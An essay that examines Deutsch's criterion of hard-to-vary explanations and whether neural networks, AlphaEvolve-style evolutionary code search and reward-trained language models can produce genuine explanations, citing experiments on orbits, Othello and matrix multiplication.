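Deutsch gives the standard illustration in his 2009 talk *A new way to explain explanation*. In the Greek myth of the seasons, Hades abducts Persephone and makes her return to the underworld every year. While she is away, her mother Demeter grieves and the earth turns cold. The myth makes a testable prediction, that winter comes everywhere at once, which is false because Australia has summer while Greece has winter. But a Greek who learned this could easily have repaired the story by saying that Demeter drives the warmth away from herself to the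 far side of the world. In a conversation with Hall, the investor Naval Ravikant adds that replacing Persephone with Nike and Hades with Zeus would not change the predictions.

The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis leans by about 23.4° and keeps pointing in the same direction while the Earth orbits the sun. At latitude $\varphi$ in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, the noon sun stands $90^\circ-\varphi+23.4^\circ$ above the horizon at midsummer and $90^\circ-\varphi-23.4^\circ$ at midwinter. The sunlight falling on level ground is proportional to the sine of that angle. In Athens, at 38° north, these angles are 75.4° and 28.6°, so a square metre of ground gets about twice as much light at noon in June as in December. The same geometry reverses the seasons at 38° south, and no adjustment to the lean could give both places summer in the same month. The size of the lean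 cannot be adjusted either, because a lean of 10° would make the noon sun in Athens range only from 42° to 62°, which anyone could refute by measuring the shadow of a stick.

Deutsch thinks scientists reject most theories as bad explanations, without testing them. In "The Theory of Everything", the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he gives the example of a theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. The theory is testable, but nobody bothers to test it, because it includes no explanation of how grass would cure a cold, and there are infinitely many theories like it.

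### Attempts to measure it

Deutsch has not turned "hard to vary" into a formula. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, tried to find one by separating two quantities, both of which are better when lower. Internal variability is how much one can change a model without changing its predictions, as when Nike replaces Persephone. External variability is how much one has to change a model to fit new data from outside the range it was built for.

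Elton suggests measuring internal variability by the size of the "Rashomon set", all the models of a given type that fit the data equally well. For external variability, he suggests counting how many bits of extra program it takes to turn the existing model into one that reproduces the new data. This measure is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. He admits that nobody has an easy way to find the size of a Rashomon set, and that Kolmogorov complexity, like Solomonoff's predictor, is uncomputable. One also has to limit which changes count, because enough additions and deletions can turn any theory into any other.

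Reordering the 24 units in a layer of a small neural network gives about $6\times10^{23}$ settings of the weights that all produce the same outputs. Physicists can likewise write Newton's mechanics in terms of forces or energies and get the same predictions, and it would be odd to count this against the theory. The number of different accounts of the world that fit the facts is what matters, and counting weight settings does not measure it.

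Elton's external measure seems to miss Deutsch's point. The myth needs only one extra sentence to fit the Australian seasons, so it scores rather well, even though Deutsch's objection is that it is so easy to repair. If Australia had turned out to share the Greek winter, astronomers would have had to abandon the tilted-axis theory, which would then have scored worse than the myth. The measure tracks whether a theory keeps being right about new things, which Deutsch calls its "reach". Deutsch thinks theories have reach *because* they are hard to vary, so measuring a theory's reach is no substitute for measuring how hard it is to vary.

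Some readers suspect that Deutsch's preference for hard-to-vary explanations is just Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories. A comment on *the worldview of david deutsch*, a post on LessWrong, describes a hard-to-vary explanation as one with no redundant parts, and calls this more subjective than measuring the length of a program. Deutsch rejects the comparison because "Demeter did it" is very simple but also very easy to vary. He has a point, though a Bayesian would reply that a program that modeled Demeter's moods well enough to produce the dates of the seasons would not be short.

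The most usable version of this distinction comes from machine learning. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of learning chess from two second-hand puzzle books. A previous owner has marked the solutions with red arrows in one and written them in by hand in the other. A learner could master both books by following the arrows in the first and reading the handwriting in the second, but couldn't solve the puzzles in an unmarked third. Ordinary training encourages learning separate shortcuts like these because it averages the gradients from different sources. If the first book pushes the "follow arrows" weight by 1 and the second by 0, the average is 0.5, so the weight changes. The paper's alternative changes a weight only if enough of the sources push it in the same direction. This rule stopped a network from memorising pictures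 with random labels, where there is no shared pattern to find.

This improves on plain averaging and captures part of what is wrong with the myth. But it selects for patterns that hold across many situations, and such a pattern may explain nothing. For example, planets in every solar system move in roughly elliptical orbits, and people knew this about our own planets for decades before Newton explained it.

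### The oracle

In *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist gives us an "oracle" that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing. Given the design of a spaceship, the oracle could predict that the ship would explode on take-off, but it could not design the ship or show us how to prevent the explosion. To improve the design, somebody would have to understand how the ship was supposed to work. The oracle would spare us the cost of laboratories, but it would not replace theories. Deutsch adds that we already have such an oracle, the physical world, which gives the result of any experiment we carry out.

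Someone who didn't understand how to build a spaceship could feed designs to the oracle until one worked. If a spaceship involves only a hundred yes-or-no choices, there are about $10^{30}$ designs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about forty trillion years. But a search that built on partial successes would be far quicker. Evolution produced wings this way, without any theory of flight. A good enough predictor combined with a good enough search could therefore produce a great deal of technology, so Deutsch's example understates what people could do with such a predictor.

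Someone could describe to Deutsch's oracle an experiment in which a hundred physicists spend ten years on the spaceship problem, and ask what their final report will contain. Deutsch allows that some experiments would be too complex to type in, and this is surely one of them. But the example shows that predictions can contain explanations. Language models predict text, and some text consists of explanations, so classing them as predictors doesn't settle whether they can explain.

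Most trained networks are in a worse position than the oracle, because they learn from whatever happened rather than from every possible experiment. Thomas emphasises that the same observations can come from different causes. Barometers fall before storms, and someone who had only watched might conclude that falling barometers cause storms. Pushing the needle down by hand would show that they don't, but nobody could work this out from the records without a causal assumption. The same limit applies to people. Astronomers had never moved a planet, and they found out what moves planets by guessing. The question is whether training ever leads a network to make a similar guess.

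### A network trained on orbits

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton then explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies, proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's force law.

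The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the bodies at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so each position became a pair of tokens. Then they trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 109 million weights to predict the next token. On orbits that were not in its training data, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

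Next they trained the network a little further on new tasks, reasoning that a learner with little data falls back on what it already knows. In one test they gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our eight planets and had it predict the rest. The forces it predicted were wrong in both direction and size. In a larger test they trained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 systems. They then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched its predictions, and repeated the search on five samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies.

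| Sample | Law that fits the network's answers |
|---|---|
| True law | $F \propto \dfrac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$ |
| Galaxy 1 | $F \propto \left(\sin\!\left(\dfrac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\dfrac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $F \propto \cos\!\left(\sin\!\left(\dfrac{0.48}{m_1}\right)\right)$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $F \propto \sin\!\left(r+8569.2+\dfrac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
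| Galaxy 5 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. None of the five laws contains both masses, and three leave out distance. The task was feasible. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple program that averages the two most similar known cases, the formula search found Newton's law in all five samples.

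One objection is that the network could not have inferred the masses from the orbits, because a heavier planet is pulled proportionally harder and so its path hardly depends on its own mass. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by revealing the force at two points in each test system, which left only the distance to work out. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The formula for its answers was $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$, which is also wrong.

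The experiment is good evidence for Deutsch's claim that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee an explanation. It is weaker evidence that training cannot produce one, because Newton's theory had no advantage over Kepler's on these orbits. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other and computed each path by solving Kepler's equation. For a planet in a given system, both theories need four numbers to fix the orbit and one more for the strength of the sun's pull. Newton's theory is superior because it also covers comets, tides, falling apples and the small disturbances that planets cause in each other's orbits, none of which were in the data.

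Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, and had to fill in the remaining values without being told that they were forces. Most of the results were poor, although all three models could have stated Newton's law if asked. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the result is mainly useful as an example of a system failing to use an explanation it could state.

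### Kepler or Newton, depending on the window

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the numbered bins used to encode positions. To an untrained network, bins 3,500 and 3,501 are as unrelated as the words "cat" and "Tuesday", and it has to learn from examples that they are neighbours. The network released by Vafa and colleagues had learned this only roughly. Without an accurate map of positions, it could not work out distances, let alone a law that depends on them.

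Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks plain coordinates and added random noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network could see. To find out what the network was calculating, they used linear probes, which measure how closely a weighted sum of its internal activity matches a given quantity, with a score of 1 for a perfect match.

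| Past positions visible | Match with the force | Match with the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a long window, the network fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued along it, as Kepler might have done. With a window of two positions, it calculated forces. There is a simple reason for this. If $\vec r_t$ is the position at step $t$, Newton's laws give, for a short interval $\Delta t$,

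$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-(\Delta t)^2\,GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. A network that is given only $\vec r_t$ and $\vec r_{t-1}$ has little to learn except that pull.

A general-purpose network can learn to represent Newtonian forces without being programmed with the law of gravity. But the researchers chose a window of two because they knew that Newton's laws need no more, which was a large part of Newton's discovery. They also gave every sun the same mass, so that the force depended only on position. The Keplerian network, which had the long window, predicted better, so selecting by accuracy alone, as training does, would have favored it over the Newtonian one.

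Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so their work does not show whether the two-position network would apply Newton's law to a new task. The original finding still holds for the network that Vafa and colleagues trained, but it no longer supports a conclusion about transformers in general.

### What networks contain

Other researchers have found networks that do form internal models of what produces their data. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board, and could read the state of the board from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a disc on the internal board, the network switched to moves that would be legal on the altered board. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that had learned addition on a "clock" with 113 hours from only 30% of the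 possible sums. It turned numbers into angles and combined them using trigonometric identities, a method nobody had given it.

There is similar evidence for full-sized language models. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked one of the company's models for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found internal activity that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

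Vafa and colleagues object that reading a quantity off a network with a probe shows only that the information is there, and the network might not use it to produce its output. Altering the network's activity and seeing the output change is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the network uses the information in the task at hand. Fine-tuning tests what the network would do with a new kind of task, which neither of the other methods shows.

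Vafa and colleagues also ran such a test on Othello. Their transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, but when they trained it on small new tasks that depended on the board, it often treated different boards as the same. It tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, so it had kept roughly as much information about the board as its original task required.

Their own results are mixed, though. With 100 examples, the trained transformer scored 0.62 out of 1 at telling boards apart, while an untrained one scored 0.84. But on the more natural task of saying which colour has more discs, the trained network reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%. Whatever the trained network had learned about the board helped considerably with a new problem.

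In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) calls this mixture "fractured understanding". He argues that networks often learn real regularities, but represent them in quantities that don't match natural ones such as mass and distance, and spread them over many fragments that each work locally. This account fits the orbit and Othello results better than the claim that networks only predict. It also partly supports Deutsch. A collection of local fragments is easy to vary, since one can change a fragment without disturbing the rest.

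### Explanation as compressed prediction

Freeborn's account suggests an objection to where Deutsch draws the line. Freeborn holds that a system understands something to the extent that it contains a compact model that captures real patterns and predicts reliably. He does not claim that this amounts to scientific explanation in the fullest sense, but someone could go further and say that explanations are the best compressed predictions. For example, the moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple in a tree, and it accelerates towards the Earth at about 1/3,600 of the apple's rate. Newton's law of gravitation gives both accelerations with one formula. If explaining them takes nothing more, then a network under enough pressure to compress enough varied data will end up with explanations.

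Deutsch had answered this in *The Fabric of Reality*. Suppose someone memorises a formula that gives every planetary position in the astronomical archives. The formula covers infinitely more cases than the archives do, but Deutsch says it "expresses no more understanding of the motions of the planets". In his view, general relativity *consists* of the claim that matter curves space and time, and the predictions are some of its consequences. He therefore objects to the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that it doesn't matter whether we attribute the predictions to gravitational fields or to curvature.

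The history of astronomy offers some support for Deutsch here. In Tycho Brahe's system, the sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the sun. This system can predict exactly the same positions for the planets in the sky as one in which the Earth moves. But only someone who thought that the Earth moves would ask what keeps it going round the sun, and Newton's theory answers that question.

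But if explanations are about what is really there, Newton's is false, because general relativity has no gravitational force. Deutsch accepts this, and even allows that a good explanation can be less true than a bad one. Barnum (2012), reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity* in Physics Today, thinks it is premature to dismiss instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction, because there is no settled account of what makes one theory closer to the truth than another.

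A defender of compression can also reply that Newton's theory predicts far more than Tycho's system did, so the moving Earth did have a predictive advantage, but it took a century to show. That may be right, but it doesn't help a learner who has to choose between a moving and a stationary Earth before then. Training rewards a network for predictions that somebody can already check. In 1600 those predictions did not favour a moving Earth, so Newton's predecessors had to prefer it for some other reason.

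## Where new ideas come from, in people and in trained systems

An astronomer who preferred a moving Earth in 1600 held an idea that the observations of the time did not favour. Deutsch thinks all new explanations go beyond the evidence in this way. Since past data do not contain them, he concludes that training on those data cannot produce them. In his view, training can adjust the ideas a system already has, or choose among them, but somebody must have had those ideas first. If a trained system seems to produce a new explanation, critics can reply that the credit belongs to its programmers or to the people who wrote its training text.

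"Creative Blocks" gives an everyday example of an expectation that goes beyond past data. Deutsch had seen calendar years begin with "19" thousands of times, but he was not surprised when they began with "20" instead. He even expected to wait 17,000 years for the next "19", although nobody has lived through such an interval. In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong thread about the essay, a reader objected that information is either in the brain from birth or comes from past experience, and that people learn about dates from parents and teachers. That explains how a child learns the calendar, but not how anyone invented it. The reader also overlooked a third source of ideas, varying existing ones and keeping the variations that work. Critical rationalists agree that new ideas can arise this way, so they need to show that trained systems cannot produce them in the same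 way.

Deutsch's claim that updating cannot generate hypotheses is right about a scheme in which someone lists the hypotheses beforehand. A program that weighs "fair coin" against "two-headed coin" will never arrive at a coin weighted to land heads 70% of the time. But a language model has no such list. It gives some probability to every possible text, including a correct explanation of dark matter if words can express one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ texts of a thousand tokens. Training only moves probability among texts that were already possible, but a novelist also only chooses among texts that the alphabet allows. If an untrained network would write a certain explanation once in $10^{4699}$ attempts and a trained one writes it once in a thousand, the trained network's ability to produce it comes almost entirely from training.

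The point about past data applies to people as well as machines. Nothing Einstein had seen or read before 1907 contained general relativity. The argument therefore depends heavily on who deserves credit for what a trained system produces.

### The programmer's knowledge

In chapter 7 of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch doubts that any evolutionary program has ever created knowledge. Researchers who want a robot to walk might write a language of leg movements, generate random programs in it, keep the ones that carry a simulated robot furthest, and alter those slightly to get the next batch. The robot eventually walks, but Deutsch suspects that the knowledge came from the people who designed the legs and the language. He proposes a stricter experiment, in which researchers take a robot that is already in use for something else and happens to be able to walk, replace its program with random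 numbers, and let ordinary processor errors supply the mutations. If the robot ever walks better than it did at the start, he will admit he was wrong.

*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a LessWrong post, applies the objection to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to the post, AlphaGo runs on knowledge that its programmers put there, much as a dog runs on knowledge that evolution put there. One commenter objected that if the programmers had supplied the knowledge, they would have to be the best Go players in the world. Another pointed to AlphaZero, a successor that started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi and mastered the games by playing against itself. The post's defenders replied that the programmers had known that self-play works for chess and not for poetry, and that this was knowledge about the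 domain.

Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different pieces of knowledge. The programmers knew that self-play suits games with fixed rules and a clear winner, but they did not know which moves win. The rules of Go imply the answer, but knowing the rules does not mean knowing everything that follows from them, just as learning Euclid's axioms does not mean knowing every theorem of his geometry. Later in the thread, the post's writer defines knowledge as information that solves a problem, and by that definition AlphaZero gained knowledge that nobody had given it.

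*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes a case close to Deutsch's own example. A team was evolving a range of gaits for a six-legged robot, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that the robot could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the program found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The researchers had not supplied that idea, though Deutsch could fairly say that they had supplied the simulator and the means of describing gaits.

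His stricter experiment would exclude this case, but it probably excludes too much. Almost any change to a program made of random numbers leaves it as useless as before, so selection has almost no improvements to keep. If the robot never walked, that would show that random numbers are a bad starting point, not that a process with a better starting point creates nothing. Popper himself held that every learner starts with inborn expectations, and nobody credits a child's discoveries to its genes for that reason.

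The same thread shows how hard it is to find a counterexample that defenders of the objection could not explain away. One defender said that a dog that learns to open a box is only tuning behaviour that its genes already contain. A critic brought up orcas that strand themselves on beaches to catch seal pups. Only two pods are known to do this, and the adults seem to teach the young. The defender guessed that something in the orcas' genes caused the behaviour. If an inherited mechanism is enough to deny orcas credit for a new idea, it should also be enough to deny people credit for theirs. Critical rationalists avoid this conclusion by adding a separate premise, that only the human mechanism is universal.

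The objection is stronger when it credits the people who wrote the training text, because that text is full of explanations and a model may be repeating one. It is weaker for results that nobody had written down, such as the solutions AI systems found to open mathematical problems in 2026. People had supplied many of the ideas used in those proofs, but human mathematicians also get most of the ideas they use from other people.

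### Evolution without understanding

Biological evolution is the clearest case of an unintelligent process that creates knowledge. In 1960 Donald Campbell argued that human creativity also works by variation and selection. The variations have to be blind, meaning that they are produced without prior knowledge of which will succeed. Nielson and Elton applied Campbell's theory to machine learning.

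People do not try things at random when they repair a car, because they have expectations about what will work. *The Principle of Blind Variation* summarises Campbell's view that these expectations come from the remembered successes of earlier trial and error. On his account, foresight is a shortcut produced by blind variation, and people who go beyond what such shortcuts cover are guessing blindly again.

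The meaning of "blind" has caused a long dispute among psychologists. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, tries to settle it with three numbers for each idea, all between 0 and 1. They are the probability $p$ that the thinker comes up with it at the outset, its eventual usefulness $u$, and the thinker's prior knowledge $v$ of that usefulness. He defines

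$$\text{creativity}=(1-p)\,u\,(1-v),\qquad \text{sightedness}=p\,u\,v$$

An engineer's choice of a standard bolt might have $p=0.9$, $u=1$ and $v=0.9$, which gives a creativity of 0.01 and a sightedness of 0.81. A strange idea that turns out to work, with $p=0.1$, $u=1$ and $v=0.1$, has a creativity of 0.81 and a sightedness of 0.01. The definitions almost guarantee that creative ideas are blind, so they do not prove that Campbell was right about how people think. But they do show that a blind guess need not be random. A language model's suggestion can draw on everything the model has learned and still be blind, if nothing in the model established whether it would work.

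Gabora (2013) thinks that variation and selection is the wrong model for human creativity. When an artist makes a series of sketches, as Picasso did for *Guernica*, each sketch changes the standard by which the artist judges the next, so the sketches don't compete under one fixed standard. Deutsch describes the search for explanations in much the same way, although he thinks of it as a kind of evolution. He writes that objectives are themselves ideas, which people create and improve as part of the search. This suggests replacing the complaint that trained systems cannot vary their ideas with a more specific one, that they vary them under a standard that never changes.

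Deutsch accepts that evolution creates knowledge, since the genes for a bird's wing contain information about how to fly. But in *The Beginning of Infinity* he distinguishes this kind of knowledge from explanatory knowledge. Because it explains nothing, it rarely applies far beyond the conditions that shaped it. Every intermediate organism must also survive, whereas a person can consider and reject many bad designs before building one.

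This distinction limits the knowledge that evolution itself can create, but not what its products can create. Evolution built brains that have explanations, though it has none itself. Similarly, even if gradient descent can find only what works, without any account of why, the network it builds might be able to explain things. Deutsch's claim about updating concerns the process that sets the weights, so it does not settle whether a network with those weights can come up with a new explanation. Deutsch could reply that evolution took billions of years and, as far as we know, produced an explainer only once. That is a fairly good reason to think success unlikely, but the argument needs to show that success is impossible.

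### Programs that propose and programs that test

Some recent systems are designed to work by something close to conjecture and criticism. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used a language model to write short functions, ran and scored each one, and gave the best ones back to the model for the next round. Its best-known result was on cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

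Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can rewrite programs of several hundred lines. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and returns a score. The system then repeats the following steps.

1. It picks a program from its database, along with a few other good ones for inspiration.
2. It puts them, with their scores, into a request to a language model.
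3. The model proposes specific changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the database, where a good score makes it more likely to be the basis of later proposals.

The most famous result of this loop is about multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The school method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, though it needs more additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes $7\times7=49$ multiplications instead of 64. For 56 years nobody found a method of this kind with fewer than 49 that worked for ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve found one with 48, which uses complex numbers.

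The saving grows when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes $49^5\approx282$ million multiplications by Strassen's method and $48^5\approx255$ million by the new one, about 10% fewer. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that people already knew of other 4×4 methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but those do not work on blocks, so they do not give this saving.

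AlphaEvolve found the method with 48 multiplications by improving a program that uses gradient descent to search for such methods, rather than by guessing the method directly. Over 15 rounds of changes, the language model added random noise to help the search explore, added a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values, and changed how the starting point was chosen. Many of these changes came with a comment giving a reason, such as that smaller starting values would encourage solutions with fewer multiplications. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) points out that the model draws on the logic of earlier programs and on advice from the human user to make mutations like these, rather than changing characters at random.

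The amount of invention in such a run varies. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four similar systems on 16 tasks in mathematics and programming. The most common change was adjusting a number in the program. Changes to a program's structure were less common but more likely to raise the score. In one of these, the model replaced a ring of 14 points with two rings of seven, one inside the other. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The best score typically came from a few lucky changes, and the rest of the run didn't improve it. When the researchers checked programming tasks with hidden tests, two of the four systems did worse than their public scores suggested on at least 30% of the tasks.

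Most of this consists of adjusting numbers and retrying old ideas, but so does most human research. More importantly, structural changes did occur, and they helped. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that the supply of ideas was a bottleneck in sciences outside mathematics, and reported better results when the system read the literature before making proposals.

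Mathematicians have kept using the approach. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applied it to the maximum number of ones a table of zeros and ones can hold if no choice of rows and columns gives an all-ones block of a given size. For a 3×3 table with no 2×2 block of ones, for example, the maximum is six. AlphaEvolve's language model stays the same throughout a run, however many attempts it has made. A newer system, TTT-Discover, retrains its model on the problem while working on it, so that successful attempts change what the model is likely to propose next.

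Popper summed up the growth of knowledge in four steps: a problem, a tentative theory, the elimination of errors, and the new problem that results. AlphaEvolve has a counterpart to each step.

| Popper's step | What carries it out in AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|
| Problem | A person states it and writes the evaluator |
| Tentative theory | The language model proposes a change |
| Elimination of errors | The evaluator scores the changed program |
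| New problem | A surviving program becomes the next one to improve, or a person changes the task |

Clearly, the language model makes conjectures and false ones get eliminated. The weak points are in the first and last rows. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people use AlphaEvolve, notes that the system cannot modify its evaluator. It compares using AlphaEvolve to ordinary science, in which many details of an experiment become clear only after it has begun. In AlphaEvolve, a person has to notice that the score is rewarding the wrong thing and rewrite the evaluator. The evaluator is the fixed standard that Deutsch and Gabora object to.

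Criticism in the loop is also narrower than what Popper had in mind, because the evaluator tests the program but not the reason given for it. If smaller starting values helped for a different reason than the one in the comment, the program would score just as well, and the false explanation would stay in the code. Deutsch would say that such a loop, like evolution, finds what works without finding out why.

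Neither limitation is inherent to language models. AlphaEvolve can already use a model to grade qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as simplicity, and a developer could have one model criticise another's reasons or propose a better evaluator. This might not work well, but any failure would come from the model's poor judgment rather than a missing step in the process.

### Whether reward training adds abilities

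In systems like AlphaEvolve, most of the knowledge behind the proposals comes from the language model's training. A related dispute is whether training by reward gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. The second answer would fit Deutsch's view, since it would mean that training by reward selects among ideas without adding any.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, it solves it at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

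$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@k is the average of this number over a set of problems. Suppose there are two problems, A and B, and reward training makes a model much better at A, but the model stops solving B.

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

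Yue and colleagues found that a trained model does far better than its base model on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems when both get many attempts. They found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual puzzles, using open models with up to 32 billion weights. In one training run, the success rate on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions widened the range of problems it could solve. This fits the view that new abilities have to come from somebody else's text, although here the text came from another model.

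The likely mechanism is that reward favours a model's better attempts over its worse ones, so the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. Yue and colleagues used eight attempts per problem in their training runs. With batches of that size, a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 tries will produce a success in only about one batch in 1,250. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that the problems that most require new ways of reasoning provide no signal, but that training on a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this and extend what the base model can do.

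*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the measurement because pass@k counts a correct answer even if the reasoning is wrong, and a base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes be right by luck. When its experiments required both the answer and the reasoning to be correct, the reward-trained models did better for every number of attempts. This is a serious objection to the mathematical results, but luck probably doesn't explain all of them. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 hard school problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess will hardly ever pass all the tests.

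*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a better reason to think that reward can create abilities. It argues that making a model better at small steps lets it build long chains of reasoning that it could not produce before. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the rate for each step to 90%, the model will complete it about 12% of the time. Training only sharpened what was there, in the sense that the model could already do each step, but without training it would almost never have produced the whole solution.

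The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that the usual way of training with rewards mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve, and *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites later evidence that reward mainly activates or rearranges abilities the model already had. Both conclusions describe how developers have usually trained models with rewards, and neither sets a limit on what reward could do. Yue and colleagues contrast their results with Go programs, which discovered new strategies through reward.

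More importantly for the Popperian argument, the base model is also a product of training, so if reward only brings out abilities that were already there, predicting text must have put them there. A critical rationalist can still say that the people who wrote the text deserve the credit, but the experiments on reward provide no evidence for that.

### Abduction

A version of the argument that does not depend on Popper comes from the American philosopher Charles Peirce. He distinguished three kinds of inference and illustrated them with a bag of beans.

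| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are from this bag. | These beans are white. |
| Induction | These beans are from this bag. These beans are white. | All the beans in this bag are white. |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are white. | These beans are from this bag. |

Abduction is forming a hypothesis that would explain something. It is the central topic of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Erik Larson. In the closing chapter, *The End of Science?*, Larson (2021) argues that current AI performs induction, that general intelligence needs abduction, and that nobody knows how to program abduction. He says there is no way to get from induction to abduction because they are provably distinct.

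This version improves on Deutsch's because Larson accepts that machines perform induction, so he can explain their successes without contradicting his own premises. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because one operation can be built out of a different one, as multiplication can be built from repeated addition. Even if training is purely inductive, the trained network may not be. Larson's argument has the same gap as Deutsch's claim about updating, since evolution does not perform abduction but produced people who do.

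Peirce's account also explains little about where hypotheses come from. He described abduction as noticing a surprising fact, seeing that it would be unsurprising if some hypothesis were true, and so suspecting that the hypothesis is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that anyone who reasons this way must already have thought of the hypothesis. In the example with the beans, someone has already mentioned the bag. Larson means something closer to thinking of the bag when no one has mentioned it, and calling this "abduction" doesn't explain how people do it.

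In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) asks whether a language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented general relativity. Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on its theorem-proving system AlphaProof, thinks it could not. He mainly argues against the idea that discovery is data compression, in which a learner looks for shorter descriptions of its observations.

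A program trained to reduce its prediction errors would have found almost none to reduce in Newton's theory of gravity. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that gravitational mass equals inertial mass, which is why all bodies fall at the same rate. The only known anomaly was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not account for, amounting to 43 seconds of arc per century, or about a fortieth of the moon's apparent width. Astronomers had proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain it, and adding a planet was easier than giving up flat space. They did not measure the bending of starlight, which confirmed Einstein's general relativity, until 1919, four years after he published the theory.

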